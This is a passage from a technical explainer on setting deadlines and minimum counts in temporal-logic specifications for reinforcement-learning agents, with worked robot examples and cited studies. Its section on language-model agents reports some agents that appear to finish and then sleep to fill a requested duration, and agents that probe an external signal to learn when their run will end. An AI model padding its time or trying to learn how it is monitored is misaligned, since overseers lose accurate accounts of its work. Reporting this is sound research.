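A strategy with finite memory cannot keep one colour for arbitrarily long and still change it later, just as the depot robot with m memory settings cannot stay longer than m steps and then leave. If no colour lasts more than k steps, p always comes within 2k steps. Conversely, a system that can guarantee p within k steps can switch colours every k steps and win the new game. In the worst case, the question therefore takes doubly exponential time, growing like 2^(2ⁿ) with the problem size n, which is no worse than for plain LTL.

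Finding the smallest bound seems to be harder. Zimmermann claimed in 2011 that this also takes doubly exponential time. A corrected version with the same title (Zimmermann, 2012) reports a mistake in one of the proofs, and its repaired algorithm takes triply exponential time. For n = 3, 2^(2ⁿ) is 256, while 2^(2^(2ⁿ)) is about 10⁷⁷. Nobody had then settled whether a faster exact algorithm exists.

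Tentrup, Weinert and Zimmermann (2015), in *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time*, get the running time back to doubly exponential by accepting a bound that may be up to twice the optimum. Their algorithm finds the smallest k for which the system can win the colour game without keeping any colour longer than k steps, and returns 2k. The optimum lies between k and 2k, so if the algorithm returns 12, it is between 6 and 12.

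They tested this on controllers that hand out resources, one per step. One test had six resources, two of them urgent. The tool found controllers that guaranteed the urgent ones within 6, 4 and 2 steps, and these needed 6, 8 and 12 memory states respectively. The smallest controller grants the six resources in turn. Its actual bound is 5 steps, but the tool can only report even numbers because it doubles k. For a bound of 2, a controller can give two of every three steps to the urgent resources and the third to one of the other four, a schedule that repeats after 12 steps. Finding the 12-state controller took 72 seconds. Establishing that no 8-state controller could guarantee the same bound took 1,009 seconds, and with nine or more resources even the plain LTL solver exceeded its limit of 100 minutes.

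Memory and promptness trade off in general. Tentrup and colleagues construct specifications for which doubling the controller's memory roughly halves the best bound it can guarantee. Limiting a controller's size therefore also limits how prompt it can be.

Leaving the bound open works for these algorithms because they have a complete model of the system, but it doesn't help an agent that learns from its own runs. However long the robot has waited, some larger k might still hold, so, as with F delivered, it gets no evidence against waiting. Training therefore needs a specific number, and even the random deadline from the previous section needs an expiry rate.

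### Computing the deadline from the environment

If each step completes a task with probability 0.2, the probability of finishing within k steps is 1 − 0.8ᵏ. This is 0.945 for 13 steps and 0.956 for 14, so the shortest deadline that gives at least a 95% chance of success is 14 steps. The average completion time is 5 steps, but about one run in three would miss a deadline of 5.

*Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* (Ummels and Baier, 2013) defines a quantile for an MDP as the smallest budget within which a goal is reached with at least a given probability. The budget can be time, energy or any other quantity that accumulates, so the same calculation can set a deadline or a limit on battery use. The paper gives an exponential-time algorithm for MDPs and a faster one for Markov chains, which are MDPs without choices.

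In the corridor, the robot that always moves delivers within 3 steps with probability 0.896 and within 4 with probability 0.973, so a target of 95% gives a deadline of 4. A target of 99% gives 5, and 99.9% gives 7. The target can also change which policy is best. If the mail room has the risky chute, which works half the time, a target of 50% gives a deadline of 1, and only the chute can deliver that quickly.

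*Algorithms for reachability problems on stochastic Markov reward models* (2021) describes an algorithm that computes the probability of success for every budget up to some limit and picks the first budget whose probability is above the target. If no probability is high enough, it repeats the calculation with a higher limit. The search may never end if the goal can become unreachable. For example, a robot whose only route destroys one parcel in ten can't reach a 95% probability of success with any deadline.

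With two deadlines, there may be no single best pair of values. Suppose the robot must leave the mail room within x steps and deliver within y, and must meet both deadlines with probability at least 0.95. The pair x = 2, y = 5 works with probability 0.957 and the pair x = 3, y = 4 with 0.973, but x = 2, y = 4 gives only 0.947. Each working pair is stricter on one deadline and looser on the other, so the designer has to choose between them. *Parametric LTL on Markov Chains* (2014) therefore looks for all the values that reach the required probability.

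These methods need the probabilities, and designers often turn to reinforcement learning because they don't know them. One workaround is to first train an agent with a generous deadline and measure how long it takes. The measured times depend on how well the agent performs, and they will be too long if the generous deadline leads it to take more time than it needs.

### Inferring the numbers from recordings

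A designer who has recordings of acceptable behaviour can write the formula with a blank, G(ring → F≤k delivered), and find the smallest k that fits every recording. Engineers call this mining the parameter. Because every larger k also fits, an algorithm can use binary search, which halves the remaining range with each test.

Suppose 19 of 20 recorded answers to a ring took between 2 and 5 steps, and the other took 19 because somebody had blocked the corridor. The smallest deadline k that fits all 20 is 19, but it drops to 5 if the designer lets one recording fail. Under the same conditions, a new answer has at most a 1 in 21 chance of being slower than the slowest recorded one, and at most a 2 in 21 chance of being slower than the second slowest. The chance that a new answer meets the deadline is therefore at least about 95% with k = 19 and about 90% with k = 5.

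In STL formulas, the blanks can also include measured quantities. Say a robot's distance from the desk was 8, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0 metres at successive steps, starting at the ring. This recording fits "within 3 metres in 2 steps", "within 1 metre in 4 steps" and "within 0 metres in 6 steps". As with the two deadlines above, mining produces a range of combinations, and somebody has to choose among them.

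Recordings of bad behaviour set an upper limit on the deadline. If the slowest acceptable answer took 5 steps and the fastest unacceptable one took 9, any k from 5 to 8 separates them. Without such examples, a mined deadline reflects how long people or machines took, which may be much longer than they needed. If a porter always waited for a second ring before setting off, the mined deadline would be loose, and an agent trained on it could wait just as long.

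### Taking the numbers from an outside need

Sometimes the environment determines the deadline. If a robot's battery lasts 20 steps away from the charger and the trip back takes at most 6, the robot must start back within 14 steps of leaving the charger, whatever the recordings show.

The designer has to convert real time into steps. If a company promises to answer a ring within a minute and each of the robot's steps takes 25 seconds, the deadline is 2 steps, since a third step would end after 75 seconds. Rounding to the nearest step can make the deadline too long, and so can forgetting the time that passes before the robot notices the ring. Jacobs and colleagues prove a general version of this conversion for formulas without the next-step operator. If a second run differs from the first only in that periods without change last up to d times as long, a bound of k in the first run becomes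 at most d × k in the second.

Service promises often include a percentage, such as "95% of rings within a minute". This sets a minimum count of 95 in every 100 rings, and the designer must also decide whether those 100 rings form a fixed or a sliding window.

An outside need can be impossible to meet. With a deadline of 2 steps, the robot in the corridor delivers in time with probability 64%, well below 95%. Wheels that slip only one time in fifty would raise this to 96%. A deadline of 4 steps would also raise the probability above 95%, but a customer promised an answer within a minute could then wait up to 100 seconds.

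### Too tight, too loose or impossible

Suppose a robot can take a safe route, which needs 10 steps and always works, or a shortcut, which needs 4 steps but fails permanently one time in ten. The table shows the probability of meeting various deadlines if the robot starts immediately.

| Deadline | Safe route | Shortcut | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| 8 | 0 | 0.9 | shortcut |
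| 10 | 1 | 0.9 | safe route |
| 30 | 1 | 0.9 | safe route, started by step 20 |

Any deadline from 4 to 9 makes the shortcut optimal. With a deadline of 8, the robot accepts a 10% risk of never arriving in order to avoid arriving two steps late, because both count as the same failure under the formula. The designer might not notice the problem, because a satisfaction probability of 0.9 looks respectable and doesn't show that extending the deadline by two steps would raise it to 1.

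A loose deadline removes the incentive to take risks but permits delay. With a deadline of 30, a robot that waits 20 steps before taking the safe route does as well as one that leaves immediately. In the slippery corridor with a deadline of 100, waiting 90 steps lowers the probability of success by only about four in a million. An agent would need hundreds of thousands of training runs to detect the difference, so in practice a deadline of 100 is close to no deadline.

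With an impossible deadline, such as 3, every action has a value of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. If it also earns another reward, such as one for each step at a depot, it will pursue only that. A designer who sees a success rate of 0 after training also can't tell whether the task is impossible or the agent hasn't yet found the solution. In easy cases, the designer can find out by counting the moves on the shortest route. Delivering three parcels takes ten successful moves, so no robot can do it by step 9.

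Difficult deadlines cause a milder form of the same problem. The best policy meets the target of three parcels by step 10 with probability 0.11. But a robot that starts training by choosing at random between moving and waiting would succeed about once in 9,500 runs, and it would get no reward until its first success. With a deadline at step 12, it would succeed about once in 360 runs.

### Stretching a deadline that cannot be met

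If a deadline is infeasible, an algorithm can look for the smallest change that makes it feasible. Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2022), in *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis*, keep the conditions and change only the times. Suppose a robot must reach a region between steps 5 and 10, written F[5,10], but can't get there before step 15. The relaxed formula is F[5,15]. If the only possible visit is at step 3, the relaxed formula is F[3,10]. For a condition that must hold throughout an interval, the algorithm shortens the interval from either end.

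The designer sets a tolerance γ, and a deadline can move by less than γ times the number of steps in its window. Without this limit, the algorithm might accept a visit at step 100 for F[5,10], which requires a visit between steps 5 and 10. With γ = 1, the deadline for this six-step window can move by up to 5 steps, and a visit at step 15 gets a relaxation score of 5/6. A score of 0 means that the robot met the original deadline, and a score of 1 means that the algorithm drops the subtask. When there are several subtasks, the algorithm minimises their average score.

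Buyukkocak and Aksaray compare this with temporal robustness, which measures how far the timing could shift before the verdict changes. For F[5,10], a visit at step 10 and a visit at step 11 both have a temporal robustness of 0, although the first meets the deadline and the second misses it. With several subtasks, temporal robustness also depends only on the worst one, so it is the same for a plan that misses one deadline and a plan that also misses others by less.

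Other papers combine the delays differently. *Time Window Temporal Logic* (2016) measures a relaxed formula by its largest deadline extension, and *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications* (2021) uses the sum of the extensions. Suppose a robot must make three visits, each within a six-step window. In plan A, two visits are on time and the third is 6 steps late. In plan B, all three are 3 steps late. Plan B is better by the largest extension (3 steps against 6), but plan A is better by the sum (6 steps against 9).

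| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest extension | 6 | 3 | B |
| Sum of extensions | 6 | 9 | A |
| Average relaxation score, γ = 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 | A |

Under the average score, the third visit in plan A reaches a score of 1, so the robot might as well skip it. Buyukkocak and Aksaray intend this, because one very demanding subtask can otherwise ruin the rest. But the average gives every subtask the same weight, so the robot could skip the visit even if it is the important one.

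All three methods plan a route using a known model of the system. Buyukkocak and Aksaray's also needs the robot's movements to follow linear equations, so that a standard optimisation program can solve the problem in a single run. A designer could still use the relaxation score in training by giving the agent a reward of 1 minus that score. In the example with the two routes and a deadline of 8, the window from 0 to 8 has nine steps. With γ = 1, the safe route is two steps late and earns 1 − 2/9 = 0.78, less than the shortcut's 0.9. The agent switches to the safe route only when γ is above about 2.2, which lets the deadline move by about 20 steps. The tolerance sets how bad lateness is compared with failure, so it needs as much thought as the deadline.

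Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2018), in *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics*, relax a repeated deadline by counting exceptions instead of lengthening it. Their logic gives the formula "always synchronise within k steps" one of five values. The highest value means that every gap is at most k steps. The second means that this holds from some point onwards, so a finite number of longer gaps is allowed. The third means that synchronisation happens infinitely often, the fourth that it happens at least once, and the lowest that it never happens. The third and fourth values don't depend on k. A robot that has long gaps on its first day can still get the second value, while one whose gaps grow for ever gets the third.

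### Choosing the count

The same four methods apply to n, except that a larger n is harder to meet where a larger k is easier. The designer therefore looks for the largest n that the agent can achieve by the deadline. For the robot that always moves in the corridor, the probabilities are:

| Parcels required | By step 12 | By step 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.996 | over 0.999 |
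| 3 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.35 |

For a 95% chance of success, the task can require two parcels by step 12 or three by step 16. With the deadline fixed, success goes from nearly certain to impossible as the count rises by two parcels, so a guess that is off by one can make the task trivial or hopeless.

Leaving n open makes little sense because any robot that delivers once satisfies "at least n deliveries for some n". Asking how many deliveries the robot can guarantee is more useful. Mining sets the count to the smallest number in any recorded window. If a robot usually delivers 9 to 12 parcels per shift but delivered none in a shift with a power cut, the mined count is 0 unless the designer leaves out that shift. The count can also come from an outside need, such as the number of meals a ward requires at noon.

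A count that is too high causes the same gambling as a deadline that is too tight. Suppose the robot with the two routes must deliver n parcels within 30 steps, and each trip starts as soon as the last one ends. It can deliver three parcels with probability 1 by always taking the safe route. To deliver four, it must take the shortcut on two of the trips, and it succeeds with probability 0.81. The probability of success falls to 0.66 for five parcels, 0.59 for six and 0.48 for seven, and delivering eight is impossible.

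The probability of satisfying the specification for four parcels is also 0.81 regardless of the order of the trips. But the robot delivers 3.7 parcels on average if it makes its safe trips first and 3.3 if it takes the shortcuts first, because it may be lost before the safe trips begin. The specification therefore gives the agent no reason to choose the better order. A count that is too low lets the robot stop early. If n is 2 and the ward needs three meals, the robot can satisfy the specification by delivering two.

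If a combination of count and deadline is infeasible, the designer can lower n, extend k or do both. An agent delivers three parcels by step 12 with probability 0.56. Requiring only two parcels raises the probability to 0.996, and allowing four more steps for all three raises it to 0.97. The better change depends on whether people would rather have two parcels on time or three parcels late, which the formulas don't specify. Buyukkocak and Aksaray's algorithm can't compare the two changes either, because their version of STL excludes the formula that counts deliveries. It does not allow an "eventually" to be nested beside an ordinary condition, as in F(delivered ∧ X F delivered).

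## Do agents wait until the last permitted moment?

An agent waits until the last permitted moment if waiting increases its reward, and acts at once if waiting reduces it. If timing doesn't affect its reward, when it acts depends on accidents of training. Even an agent that gains by waiting has a reason to start early if it may need longer than usual.

### The depot robot with a deadline

The depot robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the depot and nothing during its two-step delivery trips. When it only had to deliver infinitely often, a longer gap between deliveries always gave a higher average reward. If it must deliver at least once every ten steps, written G F≤9 delivered, the best possible average reward per step is (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8. With a limit of k steps, it is (k − 2)/k.

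The robot reaches this average by delivering exactly every ten steps, as late as the rule allows. Adding the deadline gives the task a best policy, which it lacked before, and the robot needs only a counter up to ten to follow that policy.

A robot that delivers every four steps for its first thousand trips and every ten steps after that also averages 0.8 in the long run. With discounting, delivering early at first is no longer as good as waiting, because a trip reduces the return by less when the robot makes it later. The best discounted policy therefore uses the full ten steps from the start.

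This behaviour is harmless if a delivery every ten steps leaves nobody worse off. But if the designer chose ten as a generous limit and hoped for a delivery about every five steps, the robot will deliver about half as often as hoped. It would give up a modest amount of reward by delivering more often, averaging 0.75 with a gap of eight steps and 0.6 with a gap of five.

### When delay costs something, or nothing

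Discounting makes an agent seek rewards sooner and delay penalties. Suppose the robot makes a single trip, with a penalty of 1 when it leaves and a reward of R when it arrives two steps later, and γ = 0.9. Leaving now is worth 0.81R − 1, and each step of waiting multiplies that value by 0.9.

- If R = 2, the trip is worth 0.62, and waiting shrinks this gain. The robot leaves at once.
- If R = 1, the trip is worth −0.19, and waiting shrinks this loss. If the robot has to deliver by step 6, it leaves at step 4, where the loss is only about 0.12.

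Without discounting, costs or slipping wheels, a robot that must deliver by step 6 gets the same reward for leaving at any step from 0 to 4. When it leaves then depends on details of the learning algorithm, such as its initial estimates and how it breaks ties. The Q-learning robot that started with estimates of 1 and waited on every tie learned to leave with two steps remaining. If all estimates start at 0 and the robot breaks ties at random, its first successes raise the estimates only for the actions it took, so it tends to repeat their timing.

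Some algorithms remove even this influence. The algorithm in *Getting to school on time* (Braun, 2021) uses each real step to update the estimates for every possible number of steps left. When the robot makes a trip that starts at step 3, it therefore also learns what a trip from step 0 is worth. All departures that get the robot there on time end up with equal estimates, and the program's tie-breaking rule chooses between them.

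Some designers have looked for a reward function that gives the same reward to every run that meets the deadline, however early it finishes. *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes policies that reach a target as soon as possible from policies that reach it by the deadline. If an agent can move from A to B in one step and has two steps to do it, waiting once and then moving meets the deadline but is not the fastest policy. Liu, Lu and colleagues regard rewarding speed as a mistake when the task only sets a deadline.

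Agents learn faster if they get some reward for each step closer to the target. Liu and colleagues take this extra reward back once the agent arrives. Suppose the target is three moves away and the deadline is step 5. An agent that moves at once earns 1, 1 and then 10 for arriving, and loses 1 at each of the two remaining steps, for a total of 10. An agent that waits for the first two steps earns 0, 0, 1, 1 and then 10 − 2 = 8 for arriving at the last step, which also totals 10.

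They compared this reward with two others, one based on how far the run is from satisfying an STL formula and one based only on distance. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the agent reached the target in time. In the motor task, the agent also had to avoid a forbidden region.

| Task | Deadline (steps) | Equal reward for punctual runs | STL reward | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
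| Turning a motor to a position | 15 | 86.5 | 76.1 | 5.9 |
| Turning a motor to a position | 30 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 16.0 |
| Controlling a body's orientation | 15 | 63.6 | 51.5 | 8.8 |
| Controlling a body's orientation | 30 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 10.2 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the STL reward favoring speed. But they prove that the fastest policy meets any deadline that some policy can meet, so favoring speed cannot by itself explain why an agent is late. The paper reports only how often their own agents arrived in time, so we cannot tell from the results whether those agents used the freedom to arrive later.

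### Timed reward machines

*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can choose exactly how long to wait. It uses timed reward machines, which are reward machines with clocks. A clock measures the time since the machine last reset it, and a rule can have a guard, a condition such as "clock y is at most 14". The machine can attach a reward to a rule and can also give the agent positive or negative reward for the time it spends waiting in a state.

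At each decision, the agent now picks a delay and then an ordinary action. The action takes one time unit, so "wait 2, then move up" takes three units.

In the taxi example, the agent must pick up a passenger by time 14. The machine also gives more reward for driving slowly, which means taking more than one time unit per step. With whole-number clocks, a slow step takes two units. If the taxi is nine steps from completing the pickup, it can drive five steps slowly and four at normal speed, which takes exactly 14 units. One more slow step would make it late, and one fewer would lose reward, so the best plan completes the pickup at the last permitted moment.

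If clocks can take any value, a delay of 0.001 is enough to make a step "slow". The taxi can then collect the higher reward on all nine steps by only just meeting the condition for driving slowly, and still arrive at about time 9.

Where the agent waits can matter as much as how long it waits. In another example, two runs use the same three moves and the same three units of waiting, with γ = 0.9. The run that spends its last unit of waiting in a place with a penalty of 1 per unit has a return of about 6.4, while the run that spends it in a place with a penalty of 4 per unit has a return of about 5.1.

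### Why the best times lie at the edges

Suppose an agent earns w for each unit of time it waits and R when it acts at time t. When γ is close to 1, the discount factor γᵗ is approximately 1 − λt, where λ = −ln γ, so the agent's return is about R + (w − λR)t. This is linear in t, so the best time to act is the latest one allowed if w is greater than λR and the earliest if w is less. The agent is indifferent only if w equals λR. With γ = 0.99 and R = 50, λR is about 0.5, so the best time is the latest one allowed if waiting earns 1 per unit and the earliest if it earns 0.1.

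Roy and colleagues prove a version of this for runs with many actions:

1. Fix the order of the actions and, for each clock, the whole numbers between which it lies at each action. All runs that match this description pass the same guards.
2. Write the discounted return as a sum of terms γᵗ, one for each time at which something happens, and replace each term with 1 − λt. For a run of length T, the error in each term is at most λ²T²/2. With γ = 0.999 and T = 50, that is about 0.001.
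3. The return is now linear in the times of the actions.
4. The permitted times form a shape with flat sides. Its corners lie at whole-number times, because the guards compare clocks only with whole numbers.
5. A linear function on such a shape is highest at a corner, so some run close to a corner earns almost as much as any other run or more.

The proof therefore needs a discount factor close to 1, but for a single run the result holds for any γ below 1. Replacing each time t with u = γᵗ makes the return exactly linear in the new variables. A limit such as "the second action comes at most 5 units after the first" becomes u₂ ≥ γ⁵u₁, which is also linear, so the best values again lie at the corners.

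Sometimes the agent can approach a corner but not reach it. Roy and colleagues give an example with two moves, where the agent must delay the first by more than 0 and less than 1 time unit. It earns 5 for the first move and 7 for the second, and loses 1 per time unit of waiting. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 0.1 earns 11.13, a delay of 0.01 earns 11.28 and a delay of 0.001 earns 11.30. The return approaches 11.3 but never reaches it, because with no delay the agent breaks the rule and gets −3.7. For every permitted delay, a shorter one earns more, so no optimal policy exists.

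If waiting increases the reward, an agent that must act strictly before time 10 has no best time to act, because it can always gain by waiting a little longer, such as from 9.9 to 9.99. If it may act at or before time 10, the best time is exactly 10. The problem doesn't arise in discrete time, where "before step 10" means "by step 9".

### What the experiments with clocks found

Roy and colleagues compared several ways of handling continuous time. One divides each time unit into equal parts. With parts of 0.2 and a limit of 14, a clock and a delay can each take 71 values, so the number of state and action combinations grows quickly. Their own method uses the edge result to consider only times close to whole numbers. The agent can choose to act exactly at a whole number, just before it or just after it.

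The experiments used the taxi task, which has 500 states, and a frozen lake with 64 states, three goals, ten holes and a 0.8 chance that a move goes as planned. Each experiment ran for up to 300,000 steps, and the results are averages over ten runs.

| Task | Clocks | States in the product | States explored | Learning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, first set of rules | whole numbers | 51,000 | 1,050 | 184 |
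| Taxi, first set of rules | continuous | 1,402,500 | 3,148 | 356 |
| Taxi, second set of rules | continuous | 23,358,000 | 2,990 | 84 |
| Frozen lake, first set of rules | continuous | 2,242,368 | 5,763 | 85 |

The agents visited only a tiny part of the product, since most combinations of place, progress and clock readings cannot occur. On tasks that required substantial delays, the method based on near-whole times often earned more reward than the one using whole-number clocks. Like the counting agent, the agents also learned from imagined experience, here the same move at other clock readings and with other delays, which raised their returns and shortened their runs.

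In a separate test, the taxi had to pick up the passenger no earlier than time 12, visit a green zone within the next 15 time units and reach the destination within 15 more. Agents rewarded only at the end did not reliably learn the task, while agents with the same rules and a reward for each stage learned to complete it.

These experiments support the edge result only indirectly. An agent that can choose only near-whole times will act at those times whatever its incentives, so its behaviour is not independent evidence. However, its higher returns on some tasks suggest that it loses little by ignoring the times in between.

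### Leaving a margin

In all these examples, a move takes a known amount of time. Suppose instead that the deadline is step 10 and a trip takes 2 steps with probability 0.9 and 4 steps otherwise. A robot that leaves at step 6 always arrives in time. If it leaves at step 8, it arrives in time with probability 0.9.

Leaving at step 8 instead of step 6 gives the robot two more steps of waiting and adds a 10% chance of failure. If each step of waiting gives a reward of w and a failure gives a penalty of L, leaving later is better only if w is more than L/20. With L = 100, the robot should leave at step 6 unless the reward for waiting is more than 5 per step.

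When waiting earns reward, the best time to leave is either step 6, the last moment that allows for a slow trip, or step 8, the last moment that allows for a quick one. Leaving at step 7 carries the same risk as leaving at step 8 and earns less, and leaving at step 5 is no safer than leaving at step 6. The two-step margin between steps 6 and 8 is the extra time a slow trip needs.

In the slippery corridor with a deadline at step 6, the risk of missing it rises gradually, so the best margin is more sensitive to the value of a delivery. In the table, the robot earns an undiscounted reward of 1 for each step it waits in the mail room.

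| Value of a punctual delivery | Robot starts moving at step | Probability of arriving in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | never | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.896 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.973 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.998 |

The reward for a delivery also determines how much time the robot leaves before the deadline, even if the designer chose that reward without thinking about delay. If missing a deadline ends the robot's work for good, the robot also loses everything it would have earned later, so it leaves a larger margin.

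Alternatively, the designer can set the acceptable risk. The method in *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lets an agent pursue another reward, but restricts its actions so that the probability of finishing the task in the remaining time stays above a threshold. In the corridor, a threshold of 0.95 would let the robot wait until step 2, and 0.99 would let it wait until step 1. If waiting earns more reward, the robot will wait as long as the threshold permits. The method uses a conservative lower bound on the probability, so in practice the robot would leave somewhat earlier.

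*Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (2024) uses the allowance for failure differently. At the start of each run, the agent chooses at random between a policy that aims to complete the task and one that learns to collect other rewards. If the designer requires success in 70% of runs and the first policy succeeds in at least 90%, the agent follows the first policy with probability 0.7/0.9, or about 78%. In the remaining runs it pursues the other rewards and may ignore the task entirely.

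A trained agent can also leave too small a margin because it has never seen a slow trip. If one trip in 1,000 is slow, an agent has a 61% chance of seeing none in 500 trips. An agent that sees none has no evidence that leaving at step 8 is riskier than leaving at step 6. A designer can demand a margin, for example by rewarding temporal robustness.

### Few studies report arrival times

Research on learning with deadlines has hardly tested whether trained agents wait until the last permitted moment. Most papers report whether agents succeeded, but not when.

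| Study | Timing rule | Results reported |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | reach a target within 15, 20 or 30 steps | percentage of runs in time |
| Wang and colleagues | visit two places in fixed time windows | success rate and sample routes |
| Roy and colleagues | clock limits on several stages | return, length of runs, guards passed |
| Braun | finish within 6 or 15 steps | average reward |

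Run length is the closest measure of waiting, but it does not show how much time the agent had left at each deadline. Wang and colleagues report that when moves carried no penalty, the agent took long, exploratory paths before reaching its target within the window, and that it took more direct paths when each move carried a penalty of 5. The paper does not show whether the penalty also changed when the agent arrived.

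In one well-known case, an agent did exploit the final moments of a run. Braun's account of *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a simulated one-legged robot that earned reward for hopping forward. When the robot could observe the remaining time, it learned to lean forward just before the end, as sprinters do at a finish line. This gained a little distance, and the robot didn't need to keep its balance afterwards because the run was over.

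An agent that cannot observe the remaining time cannot plan to wait until the last permitted moment. The same paper explains that, to such an agent, the limit looks like a chance of the run ending at any step. This resembles the random deadline of geometric LTL, which gives an agent a reason to hurry. A countdown makes a deadline learnable, but it also lets the agent wait for exactly as long as the deadline permits.

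### Language-model agents under time limits

Agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually receive a deadline as a sentence in their instructions. They have no internal clock, so they must estimate the time or check it with a tool. Several tests from 2026 measure how these agents use their time, but they mostly show when agents stop working and provide little evidence of when they start.

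*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The tasks have no pass mark, so further work can raise the score until it reaches a ceiling. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used 95% of the limit on average. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 used 86% and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, used 65%, while the lowest-scoring model, Inkling, used 8%. In 91% of the 2,912 runs, the agent submitted its work before the limit, so how much time it left unused was largely its own choice.

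Cole and colleagues also ran six models with limits from 1/128 of the normal time up to the full time. All six scored higher with more time, so using most of it made sense on these tasks. The Claude models stopped at about the same share of whatever limit they had, so a longer limit made them work longer even when they were not running out of time. But time use does not explain the ranking by itself. Fable 5.2 scored 54.6%, while Astra used more of its time and scored 44.2%.

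In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for a stated duration. This differs from a deadline because stopping early also breaks the instruction. They used 222 tasks, each with three requested durations, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. In the table, a run counts as on time if its length was within 5% of the requested duration.

| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Increase in running time for a 16-fold longer request |
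|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how much time was requested. It ran over in 79% of runs with each task's shortest requested time and stopped early in 89% of runs with the longest, typically after about 30% of the requested time. It followed requests more closely on open-ended tasks. On one optimisation problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes.

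Most of Astra's misses were small overruns. These carried no penalty in the test, since the only hard limit was twice the task's longest request and the agents did not know about it. Under a real deadline, the same overruns would be failures. The test therefore does not show whether Astra would leave a margin if lateness were penalized.

A run of the right length can also contain idle time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 Astra runs and found 14 in which the agent appeared to finish and then explicitly slept. The agents were told to work for the full period, but the measured running time includes both work and sleep.

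An agent also has to know how long a task takes in order to start at the last safe moment. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), models predicted that agentic tasks would take them 5 to 10 times as long as they did. Forecasts in AgentTime were also mostly too high. An agent that relied on such forecasts would start much earlier than necessary, which would make it less likely to miss the deadline.

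*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) examines whether agents can keep track of a deadline without help. Two agents negotiated for at most 240, 300 or 360 seconds. In one condition, they were told the total time only at the start. In another, they also saw the seconds left at every turn, which would change little if they tracked elapsed time well. The paper's title describes their adaptation to time as fragile. In AgentTime, agents estimated the length of a finished run much less accurately when the time cues were removed from its record, and Sol's typical error was five times as large.

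Training can also reward last-moment behaviour directly. *Timely Machine* (2026) describes a reward for language models that work under time limits measured in seconds. A model gets nothing if it exceeds the limit, and if it succeeds in time, it gets a bonus that rises along a sine curve with the share of the limit used. The bonus is 71% of its maximum at half the limit and 98.8% at nine tenths.

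Because the curve flattens towards the end, this reward still favours leaving a margin before the limit. Suppose the task reward and the maximum bonus are both 1, and ignore a small fixed reward for punctual, well-formatted answers. Using all of the limit instead of nine tenths of it adds 0.012 to the reward but risks losing almost 2, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of running over by less than about 0.6 percentage points.

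Agents may also try to find out when a run will end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko treat control over time as a safety concern as well as a useful skill, citing a public investigation of agents, believed to come from internal OpenAI runs, that used an external signal to try to learn when a run would end.

### England's four-hour target

How people respond to deadlines can help to interpret these results. In the 2000s, the English health service required hospital emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. Mason and colleagues (2012), in *Time Patients Spend in the Emergency Department*, found that departures rose sharply just before the four-hour mark, and that a growing share of patients left in the last 20 minutes before it.

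Such a spike could mean that staff let patients wait because they still had time, like the depot robot. It could also mean that the target led staff to deal sooner with patients who would otherwise have waited five or six hours. These explanations have opposite implications for patients. Similarly, an agent that often arrives at the last permitted step might have arrived even later without the deadline. To find out, a researcher has to compare it with an agent trained without one.

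Gruber, Hoe and Stoye made this kind of comparison in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimating how long patients would have stayed without the target. They found that the target shortened affected patients' stays by about 20 minutes. Doctors also admitted more patients to hospital, which raised costs. Mortality among affected patients fell by about 14%, and the evidence suggested that this was due more to the shorter waits than to the extra admissions.

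## Do agents do exactly the minimum count?

An agent rewarded only for reaching a minimum count n gains nothing from making item n + 1, and it does better to stop at n if making items reduces its return. An agent goes past n if it can't tell which items will count, or if its reward grows with every item. Most of the evidence on real systems comes from language models, which often pad lists to reach a small minimum and fall far short of a large one.

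### A reward that stops at n

Once the automaton for "at least three deliveries" has reached "done", a fourth delivery cannot raise the robot's reward. Suppose the robot earns 1 for reaching "done" and loses 0.1 per delivery for the battery charge it uses. Its total is 0.7 for three deliveries and 0.6 for four. One or two deliveries leave it below zero, because it never reaches "done". The robot therefore does best with exactly three deliveries or, if the penalty per delivery is more than a third of the reward for reaching "done", with none.

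If the task requires at least three deliveries and deliveries carry no penalty, the agent earns the same reward for making three, four or ten. Designers often end the training episode once the task is complete, so the agent never learns what to do afterwards. If someone later lets the robot keep running, its behaviour after the third delivery is arbitrary.

An agent sometimes exceeds the minimum because it can only handle items in batches. A robot that always carries two parcels at a time has to deliver four to meet a minimum of three.

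### Spare items

Suppose a task requires five items that pass inspection. The inspector accepts each item with probability 0.9, and the agent learns the results only after handing everything in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.1 for each item.

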